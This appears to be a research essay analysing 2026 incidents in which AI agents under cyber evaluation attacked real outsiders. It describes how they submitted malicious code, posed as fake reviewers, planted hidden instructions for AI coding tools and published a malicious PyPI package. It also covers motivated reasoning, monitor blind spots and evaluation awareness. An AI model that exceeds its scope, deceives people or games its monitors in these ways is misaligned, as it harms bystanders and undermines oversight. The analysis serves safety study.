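
### The comparison with research on talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming by AI systems is in danger of repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, depended too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They also object to scheming studies that lack control conditions, use prompts that lead a model towards the behaviour, or describe its output in terms of beliefs and desires. They work at AISI, so the Astra simulation also shows whether their own institute acted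 on these criticisms.

Irregular's study is weak because it consists of selected transcripts, has no control conditions, and uses prompts that tell agents to ignore refusals and work around obstacles. Irregular writes that agents "decided" to attack, "colluded" and acted from a "sense of agency". In plainer terms, one agent produced text that urged a second agent to continue, and the second produced commands that got past a filter. This description leaves open whether either agent had a goal beyond following the prompt's instructions.

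Irregular can reasonably answer part of this criticism. It set out to test whether agents can turn to attacks without being told to, and one genuine transcript is enough to show that they can. It can also defend the pressure in its prompts, because if companies write prompts like these, their agents will behave accordingly, and the companies need to know. That justifies the study as a warning about a common way of writing prompts, but it doesn't support the claim in Irregular's summary that the agents were "told only" to download a file or retrieve a document.

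The AISI simulation addresses more of the critique. AISI counted attacks over hundreds of runs, compared three models and changed the wording of the scope. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the prompt proposed a supply-chain attack, but the setup combined a hard task, a history of failure and an apparently forgotten internet connection, all of which encourage an agent to look for another way in. AISI took these conditions from real cases, so they suit a test of whether the behaviour might recur, but they are less suitable for finding out why it occurs.

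AISI writes that Astra created fake identities to "deceive" developers, though one could object that deception requires intention. Evaluators could test for intention, as Ward and colleagues define it causally, by telling the agent that the project will accept its code whatever the developers believe. If the agent then stops inventing identities, it had intended the developers to believe in them. The published results include no such test, so for now "deceive" describes the effect the messages would have had on a human reader.

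LawZero, an organisation that wants to replace today's agents with a system that has no goals, makes the opposite case to Summerfield and colleagues in *Goals Without Authors*. It uses the term "implicit agency" for "goal-directed behavior that is not explicitly specified by the designers". In its view, models first learn to imitate goals from human writing, and reinforcement learning then makes them act on those goals more coherently. It grants that the best-known experiments contained contrived elements. In one, models threatened with shutdown resorted to blackmail, but Claude stopped when prompted to put ethical principles first. LawZero still concludes that the experiment revealed a drive towards self-preservation.

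The experiment does not support that conclusion well enough. If one sentence in the prompt removes the behaviour, the drive may be weak or may have come mostly from the original prompt. LawZero's definition is also too broad to resolve the question, because it includes the ordinary subgoals of an authorised attack, such as looking for a password.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

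Four changes to these experiments would help to distinguish the possible causes of an unrequested attack.

| Control | What evaluators change | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| A solvable version | The agent can complete the task by the permitted route | If the attacks stop, the agent attacked because it was stuck |
| An explicit prohibition | The prompt forbids the out-of-scope systems but does not suggest that they are unreachable | If the attacks stop, the agent had probably taken silence for permission |
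| A neutral prompt | The prompt contains no urgency, no demand for creativity and no account of earlier failures | If the attacks stop, the wording had encouraged them |
| A useless out-of-scope route | The route stays open but no longer leads to the objective, and the agent can find this out | If the attacks continue, the agent has a habit or some aim other than the objective |

AISI's rewritten scope is close to the explicit prohibition. The published results of the Astra simulation include none of the other three, and Irregular's published results include none of the four. OpenAI chose only the hardest problems for its honeypot test, so the test cannot show what Sol would have done on problems it could solve.

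The useless route checks the fourth condition of the working test, and evaluators could quite easily add it to the supply-chain simulation. They would keep the software project open to contributions but let the agent discover from the target's list of installed programs that the target does not use that software. If the agent attacked the project anyway, evaluators would first need to check that it had read and understood the list.

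Evaluators should also expect a rule to affect some models more than others. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy reduced Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, but Astra's only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Astra had little room to improve, which explains some of the difference, but a control that works on one model still needs to be tested on the next.

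Evaluators need about 350 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack rate from 12 to 6 per cent. Rare attacks are even harder to rule out, because an agent that attacks nobody in n independent runs could still have a true attack rate as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 500 runs without an attack, the rate could be up to 0.6 per cent, which would mean 6,000 attacks a year for an agent that does a million such tasks in that time.

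## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

AISI built its supply-chain simulation because an agent in one of its own tests had already tried such an attack on real people. The incident was not a planned experiment, so it has no control conditions. But the targets resisted, so the agent had to change its methods in ways that a fixed network rarely requires.

### An open connection and no stated limit

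In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by agents built on seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

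AISI's prompt did not specify how the agents could use the internet, and AISI had not told them to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then searched all the runs, using automated scans and manual review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm,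 and no agent had broken out of its sandbox.

Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing classifiers. Those two choices explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why Mythos 5 did so in nine runs while five of the other models did nothing similar in 44 combined runs.

### A chain of subgoals

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Willison writes that the technical report's timeline of this effort spans 34.5 hours. The agent first searched the internet for keywords connected with the exercise. It found an open-source project and, apparently by mistake, treated it as part of the task. It researched the project's maintainers, opened an account on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and submitted a change containing malicious code.

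When this did not get the code into the project, the agent wrote to both maintainers under invented names, sent files through an online transfer service, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding tool that read them. It also posted a false automated message saying the change had been approved. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and someone warned publicly that it was malware.

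The agent denied this. It then used a second account to pose as an unconnected reviewer who had found nothing wrong, and thanked that account for its "independent verification". AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

The table shows the evidence on whether each step served the assigned goal and whether the agent found another route when something blocked it. These are the second and third conditions of the working test.

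| Step | How it could serve the objective | What the agent did when it met an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the maintainers | Showed whom it had to persuade | No obstacle reported |
| Submitting malicious code | Could have opened a way into the range, if the project had belonged to it | Tried messages, files and other people's AI tools |
| Inventing identities | Made the change look as if other people supported it | Considered a fresh identity after the public challenge |
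| Changing the story | Kept the change open to approval | Followed its denial with a false witness and edits to earlier activity |

Every step depended on a mistake, because the project had nothing to do with the range and could not lead to the flag. The steps served the objective only given what the agent apparently believed. That is enough to meet the second condition, but it makes the belief itself important.

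The evidence for the third condition is much better than in the o1-preview run. People refused the code and challenged it, closing one route after another while leaving others open, which evaluators would otherwise have had to do on purpose. Each time, the agent changed its methods and kept seeking the same approval. A well-learned habit of answering criticism could produce a denial, but it is less likely to produce the delay before the second account's post. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning, the agent timed that post to read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated".

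On the first condition, AISI had not suggested any of these steps. The model may still have learned the sequence from accounts of earlier attacks on open-source software, in which case some of its behaviour followed a familiar script in a new setting. Nobody tested the fourth condition during the incident, which would have required making the project useless to the agent and letting it find out.

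### A hard task and a faulty prompt

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence in searching for a way to reach a difficult objective. The institute's later research partly supports this explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in at most 1 per cent of runs.

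When Astra, Sol and the newer Claude models stopped, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. Some of the runs in which it did not attack are therefore weak evidence of restraint, and it might have attacked more often if the attack had been easier. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it too mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of zero is also weaker evidence of restraint.

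A configuration error may explain why agents looked outside the range, which persistence alone does not explain. In a number of the July runs, the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The agent then had to either give up the objective or exceed the limits, and the prompt did not prohibit using the internet.

AISI also found the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the range as intended. Attacks therefore did not require the error, though it could still have made them much more common. Evaluators would need to compare the rates with and without the error, but AISI's post does not break the runs down this way. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs had the faulty prompt, and seven of the nine runs with unsanctioned actions were among those 20, the rates would be 35 per cent with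 the error and 9 per cent without it. If four of the nine were among them, the rates would be 20 and 22 per cent, and the error would have made no visible difference.

Even with the breakdown, the comparison would be imperfect because the runs also used different ranges. A harder range could have produced both more failures and more attempts to work around them. Running the corrected and faulty prompts equally often on the same range would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the range.

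### Coincidences read as clues

Mythos 5 often called the people it was attacking "personas", as though AISI had created them for the exercise. Several coincidences contributed to this interpretation. The project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which developers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. The model often inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent or that the exercise's designers had planted the project. Records inside the range also showed a machine contacting GitHub every minute or two, which Mythos 5 interpreted as a staged maintainer checking for new contributions.

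Järviniemi and colleagues call such inferences invalid because the observations fit a real maintainer just as well. Bayes's rule shows why that matters:

P(staged | E) / P(real | E) = [P(staged) / P(real)] × [P(E | staged) / P(E | real)]

E is the observation. The left side is the odds that the maintainer is staged after the agent has seen E, and the first ratio on the right is the odds beforehand. The second ratio is the probability of E if the maintainer is staged, divided by its probability if not. Many human developers use AI assistants and keep a CLAUDE.md file, so the second ratio is close to 1 when the agent finds one. An agent that began with odds of one to four should still have odds of one to four.

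Under the formula, the mistake could also have started earlier, with the odds the agent assigned before weighing any clues. Almost everything inside a cyber range is staged, so an agent with much experience of ranges might start with high odds that anything it finds is part of the exercise. That would be sensible for a server on the range, but an agent that applied the same assumption to a stranger on the internet could reach the wrong conclusion even if it weighed each clue without bias.

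Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches conclusions that make its approach acceptable instead of assessing the evidence. They compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the answers models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain the difference. All the invalid justifications supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

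That last result is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it may seem. Because the maintainer was real, a model that reasoned badly for any other reason would also make most of its visible errors when arguing that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would reverse the incentive. Evaluators could put a staged maintainer in the range, allow the agent to attack them, add a rule that makes the task easier if the maintainer is real, and count the bad arguments for "real" and for "staged". If the errors changed direction with the incentive, motivated reasoning would be the better explanation. If they still favoured "staged", the model would merely be too ready to believe that things are staged.

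Mythos 5 also answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this. A fixed assumption is less able to explain this increase. One possible explanation is that an agent that has spent many steps on an attack has more to lose by admitting that its target is real. But the transcript also contained more and more text that treated the maintainer as a persona, and the model may simply have been continuing that pattern.

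### What happened when researchers edited the agent's notes

To find out whether the mistaken belief caused the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They inserted up to 16 statements into the model's summary of its earlier steps, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope.

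After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 31 per cent).

According to these figures, an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, as it did when AISI rewrote the scope for Astra. But information that ought to imply the same prohibition had no visible effect, even though the model could draw the right conclusion from it when asked.

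The edited summaries also kept statements from the original run that contradicted the additions, and Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about the contradiction. A person whose notes described the same developer as both a persona and a real stranger might not know which to believe, though a cautious person would check before continuing. Developers also usually put limits in the prompt, where a model may give them more weight than it gives to its notes.

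The edits also do not fully test the fourth condition. An agent could accept that the maintainer and the internet were real and still suppose that some machine on the range would install the project's code. Telling the agent that no machine on the range would install it, as in the useless-route control, would rule out this possibility.

### A separate pattern for this kind of task

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that training on similar tasks teaches a model a separate pattern of behaviour. If so, a model that has practised many hacking challenges may have learned a way of acting in them that its training to avoid harm hardly affects. It could then answer an ethical question correctly but ignore that answer when it returns to the challenge.

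The replays fit this suggestion well. Järviniemi and colleagues propose something similar, that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. In the replays where models attacked, 11 to 57 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest contained none, as one would expect if the model were following a practised routine.

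This explanation would also account for the agent's flexibility. Hacking challenges could have taught it a general tendency to use anything within reach to get the flag, rather than a fixed sequence of steps. That tendency would satisfy the first three conditions of the working test, even though it came from training. Such an agent would pursue its own subgoals inside a challenge and might behave quite differently outside one.

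There is no direct evidence for the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training and describe their evidence about it as relatively indirect. A developer could test whether training on hacking challenges caused the behaviour by training two copies of a model, only one of them on such challenges, and comparing how they behave. Outside evaluators could give the agent an ordinary programming task that involves the same project and requires the same maintainers' approval. If Mythos 5 invented false reviewers there too, the pattern would not be specific to hacking challenges.

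Six of the seven models in the replays, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed it clearly when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

The starting point of a replay also matters. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in the 100 simulated challenges but frequently attacked in these replays, where it took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned and prepared. Finishing such a plan may be easier for a model than devising it. Anthropic published its own replays on the same day. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project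 in test*. Starting the attack therefore seems to have distinguished Mythos 5 from other models much more than continuing it did.

### What nine runs out of 43 can show

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Sol did so in one of 35 runs, or 3 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 10 to 36 per cent for Mythos 5 and about 0.1 to 15 per cent for Sol. The intervals overlap, but if the two models had been equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would have occurred only about one time in fifty.

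The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, together with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found these and used them. Runs that influence one another carry less information than the same number of separate runs, and statisticians often express the loss as a smaller effective sample:

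n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs in each connected group, and ρ is the correlation between runs in a group, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. The published counts don't allow an estimate of m or ρ, so the values in this example are invented. If the 43 runs formed groups of about five with a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent runs. Four runs with unsanctioned actions out of 20 give nearly the same rate as before, but the interval widens to 6–44 per cent.

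Reuse also changes what the count measures, which a wider interval doesn't correct. An agent that finds a ready-made account and a plan faces a different choice from one that has to think of the attack itself. If three of the nine agents had acted only because of what they found, the rate for agents acting without such help would be six out of 40, or 15 per cent. To measure that rate, evaluators have to remove everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts, which is hard to do on somebody else's website.

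The 19 actions are an even worse basis for a rate. AISI stresses that they clustered into a few connected behaviours rather than being separate incidents. An agent that meets a refusal may send a message, then send a file, then post a false review, adding three actions to the total in a single attempt. The count reflects how far a few agents went, but is a poor measure of how many agents would start behaving this way.

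AISI also stopped all runs on 28 July, so some runs counted as free of unsanctioned actions may have ended before the agent had exhausted the intended routes. The five models with no recorded unsanctioned actions had only 44 runs between them. If each had about nine, the true rate for any one of them could still be as high as 28 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Mythos 5's rate was 21 per cent in the original runs, 60 per cent in the simulated challenges and 83 per cent in Anthropic's replays. The original figure combines results from two ranges, from correct and faulty prompts, and from agents with and without inherited accounts. The simulated challenges all begin with a history of failure, and the replays begin at a chosen point in a run that ended in an attack. All three rates show that the behaviour was not a fluke, but none is an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack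 outsiders in other work.

### What AISI changed

In August, AISI promised finer controls on what its ranges can reach online, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also said it would design tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and would require a specific justification for internet access instead of allowing it by default. By October, internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic.

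On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month, AISI (2026) explained the principle that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI had also planned since August for METR to conduct an independent review. AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR for that review when Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings on 23 October, so the explanations of the incident published by then came from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model.

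Monitoring may be harder to get right than network controls. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's claim that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident at Anthropic in which the company's offline monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its target can repeat the agent's mistake, a weakness avoided by checking independently whether an address lies outside the range.

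If the new controls keep an agent off the internet, the absence of attacks on outsiders shows that the controls worked, not that the agent would have held back. Evaluators will have to use simulations to study whether agents would attack outsiders, but agents may recognise that a simulation isn't real. In the 100 simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising the test.

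## Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs and the question of what the models believed

In the UK incident, Mythos 5 mistook a real developer for part of a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic found more attacks on real organisations in the records of its own tests, and at first attributed them mainly to similar mistaken beliefs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 cyber-evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, each involving a different model.

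All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, the firm behind the MegaCorp experiments. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how likely the models are to attack outsiders. An agent could attack an outsider only if it found the open connection, and it had less reason to look for one if it could solve the exercise as intended. The review also missed a set of runs, including a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal use, had Claude review the 9.2 million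 that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

### Three responses to signs of a real target

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of an invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, and it downloaded user data and deleted an account. The model recognised at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

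Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, expecting the invented company to install it. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then argued that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

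The third model, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the environment shut down automatically after 24 hours. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Much later it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

In July Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, though it warned that three uncontrolled incidents were weak evidence. It also said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the exercise. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the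 models said.

Replays also weakened the July comparison that favoured the research model, because the run in which it stopped may have been lucky. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. But Anthropic thinks the decisions may be strongly correlated, in which case a run that doesn't stop early might never stop.

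### The same attack from different causes

An agent may attack a real company because it wrongly believes that the company is part of the exercise, or because it doesn't mind harming an outsider. A simplified decision rule shows why the attack alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose an agent attacks whenever

p × c < b

where p is the probability it assigns to the target being an outsider who has not agreed to the attack, c is the weight it gives to harming such an outsider, and b is the value it puts on getting closer to the flag. A small p and a small c lead to the same action. To separate them, evaluators can edit the transcript to change what the agent believes and replay the run, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for the UK incident.

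Anthropic did this with the transcripts of its own three incidents.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real site in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
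| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Continued with its plan in about 45%, as it did without them |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | Stopped in 0%, compared with 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |

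Opus 4.7 already believed that the site was real, so further proof made no difference, but signs that it lacked permission did. When asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75 per cent of answers. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. On average, it put the probability that the company was unconnected to the exercise at 25 per cent. A careful security tester would check first at those odds, so a false belief explains only part of the attack.

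Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays without signs of a real system and 88 per cent with them. Its actions hardly changed, which may suggest indifference. However, "might be real" includes hedged statements, so the model may still have thought a real target unlikely, and it did abandon the real registry when a message removed all doubt. It seems to care somewhat about harming outsiders but to accept a considerable risk of doing so, which is roughly what Anthropic means by "recklessness".

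Belief clearly mattered for the research model, although writing a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a heavy-handed way to change its belief. Anthropic also tested how much the model valued the flag by adding an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. It had gone on to attack strangers partly because the exercise offered no acceptable way to stop.

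Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message, although the rule was the same and still in the transcript. Neither false belief nor indifference fits this result, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect" and also found in the other two incidents. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's replays of the UK incident. A warning before the attack reduced the share of replays in which Mythos 5 began it from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent with explicit proof that the developers were real.

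Momentum is closer to scripted output than to a considered choice, because the agent's earlier steps act as the script for its next ones. Commitment to a goal would also make an agent persist, but it wouldn't explain why the agent obeys a rule now and ignores it three turns later.

### Beliefs that suit the task

The decision rule assumes that the agent forms its belief from the evidence and then decides what to do. Motivated reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues suspected in the UK incident, reverses this order, so a large b produces a small p. The agent's written trace then reads like one from an agent that made an honest mistake.

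To look for this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation. They judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model described 72 per cent as part of the simulation, ignored the question for 27 per cent, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1 per cent. The research model showed a smaller gap in the period when it was testing its surroundings, with 66 per cent in isolation and 31 per cent during the run.

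Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the separate copies had not read the model's prompt, which said that there was no internet access. A model that trusts that prompt has good reason to take a realistic website for an imitation. A fairer comparison would show the separate copies the prompt but not the model's plan or earlier reasoning. If they still judged most results to be real, the prompt could not explain the gap.

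Questions during the run give better evidence. Anthropic paused the PyPI transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Over the same period, the model met more and more signs that the internet was real. The scaffold also seems to have contributed, because the figure fell to near zero after one automatic summary of the transcript and jumped back to about 40 per cent after the next.

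The clearest sign of motivated reasoning comes from follow-up questions. When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases the model retracted the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 5 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent, although it had received no new information about the target, only a question that showed its first answer was hard to reconcile with continuing.

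A competing explanation is that training may have led Mythos 5 to assume that whatever it encounters is probably staged, because many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites and applications. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, the model took reckless or dishonest actions and excused them by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. This happened mostly in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. An assumption that settings are staged could produce the error about PyPI without any influence from the goal, but it wouldn't explain why the model changed its estimate when challenged.

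A training comparison slightly favours motivation as the explanation for the biased reasoning. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of tasks meant to teach limits. In one of these tasks, an obstacle makes success impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. If teaching a model to give up also makes it judge evidence more fairly, motivation to finish was probably distorting its judgement. However, the added tasks varied, and Anthropic says it has not found a definitive root cause. The company left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

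The PyPI run is also the one that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed. The monitor, a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it had access to the agent's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it did not. Removing the reasoning would not always help, because in the research model's run the monitor detected the harm only from what that model had written about it. The search of 481 million transcripts also used Claude as a reviewer and may have the same weakness, although it found the PyPI run again.

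### An agent that tried to stop

The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, saw that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to end the run. A configuration error in Anthropic's test program made the command fail. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it looked for other ways to reach its target. It found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

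This model never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to someone else in 1 per cent. The false belief that mattered was about who owned the machines, so an agent can go outside an exercise without believing that the outside world is simulated.

The agent's attempts to stop are also evidence that it wasn't strongly attached to the flag. Under the fourth condition of the working test, an agent should drop a subgoal once it is useless, and this one tried to drop the whole task. A program that keeps prompting a model for another action can make the model look more persistent than it is. The repeated prompts don't excuse the break-in, since the agent could have spent its remaining turns doing nothing.

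All these findings come from Anthropic, which made the models and whose test setup failed. In September it signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early November. Its other work on Anthropic is on different questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. A METR report of 5 November covers the use of AI in Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

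### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or belief that someone is testing it. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, ask it directly, or look for signs in its internal activations. Counting mentions can miss cases because a model may not write down what it suspects. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says that rates of evaluation awareness are significant and that the model does not always put it into words. Direct questions are also imperfect because the answers vary with the wording.

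A simple yes or no is also too crude a measure. It would have counted all four models in Anthropic's incidents as accurate because they were right that they were in an evaluation, even though they were wrong about where it ended.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted the systems as real but took the people for bots or actors.

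These rates may overstate the danger outside tests, because the models were right that nothing was real, and because the program running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. They may also understate it, if a model holds back when it suspects that someone is checking its conduct. Suppose a model concludes in a share s of runs that it is in a test, and causes harm at a rate h₁ in those runs and h₂ in the others. Its overall rate is

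H = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂

The table uses invented numbers, with s at 90 per cent in tests and 2 per cent in deployment.

| Model's tendency | Harm in tests (%) | Harm in deployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only when it thinks nothing is real (h₁ = 30%, h₂ = 0) | 27 | 0.6 |
| Holds back when it suspects a test (h₁ = 2%, h₂ = 30%) | 4.8 | 29.4 |

A test score alone would rank these two models in the wrong order. The same model could show both tendencies, depending on what kind of test it suspects. It might attack if it thinks the exercise contains no real people, because the attack then seems harmless, but behave well if it thinks evaluators are checking its restraint. This may explain two findings about the newer Claude models that seem to conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues found that they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, whereas Anthropic found that they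 were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation. Evaluators need to record separately whether a model suspects a simulation and whether it suspects an alignment test.

Motivated reasoning makes the low deployment figure in the table's first row less reassuring, because that figure depends on the model rarely mistaking real work for a test. If the model tends to decide that its surroundings are fake whenever it is stuck and a forbidden shortcut is available, s will rise in the situations where the mistake does damage. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and hardly ever acknowledged it.

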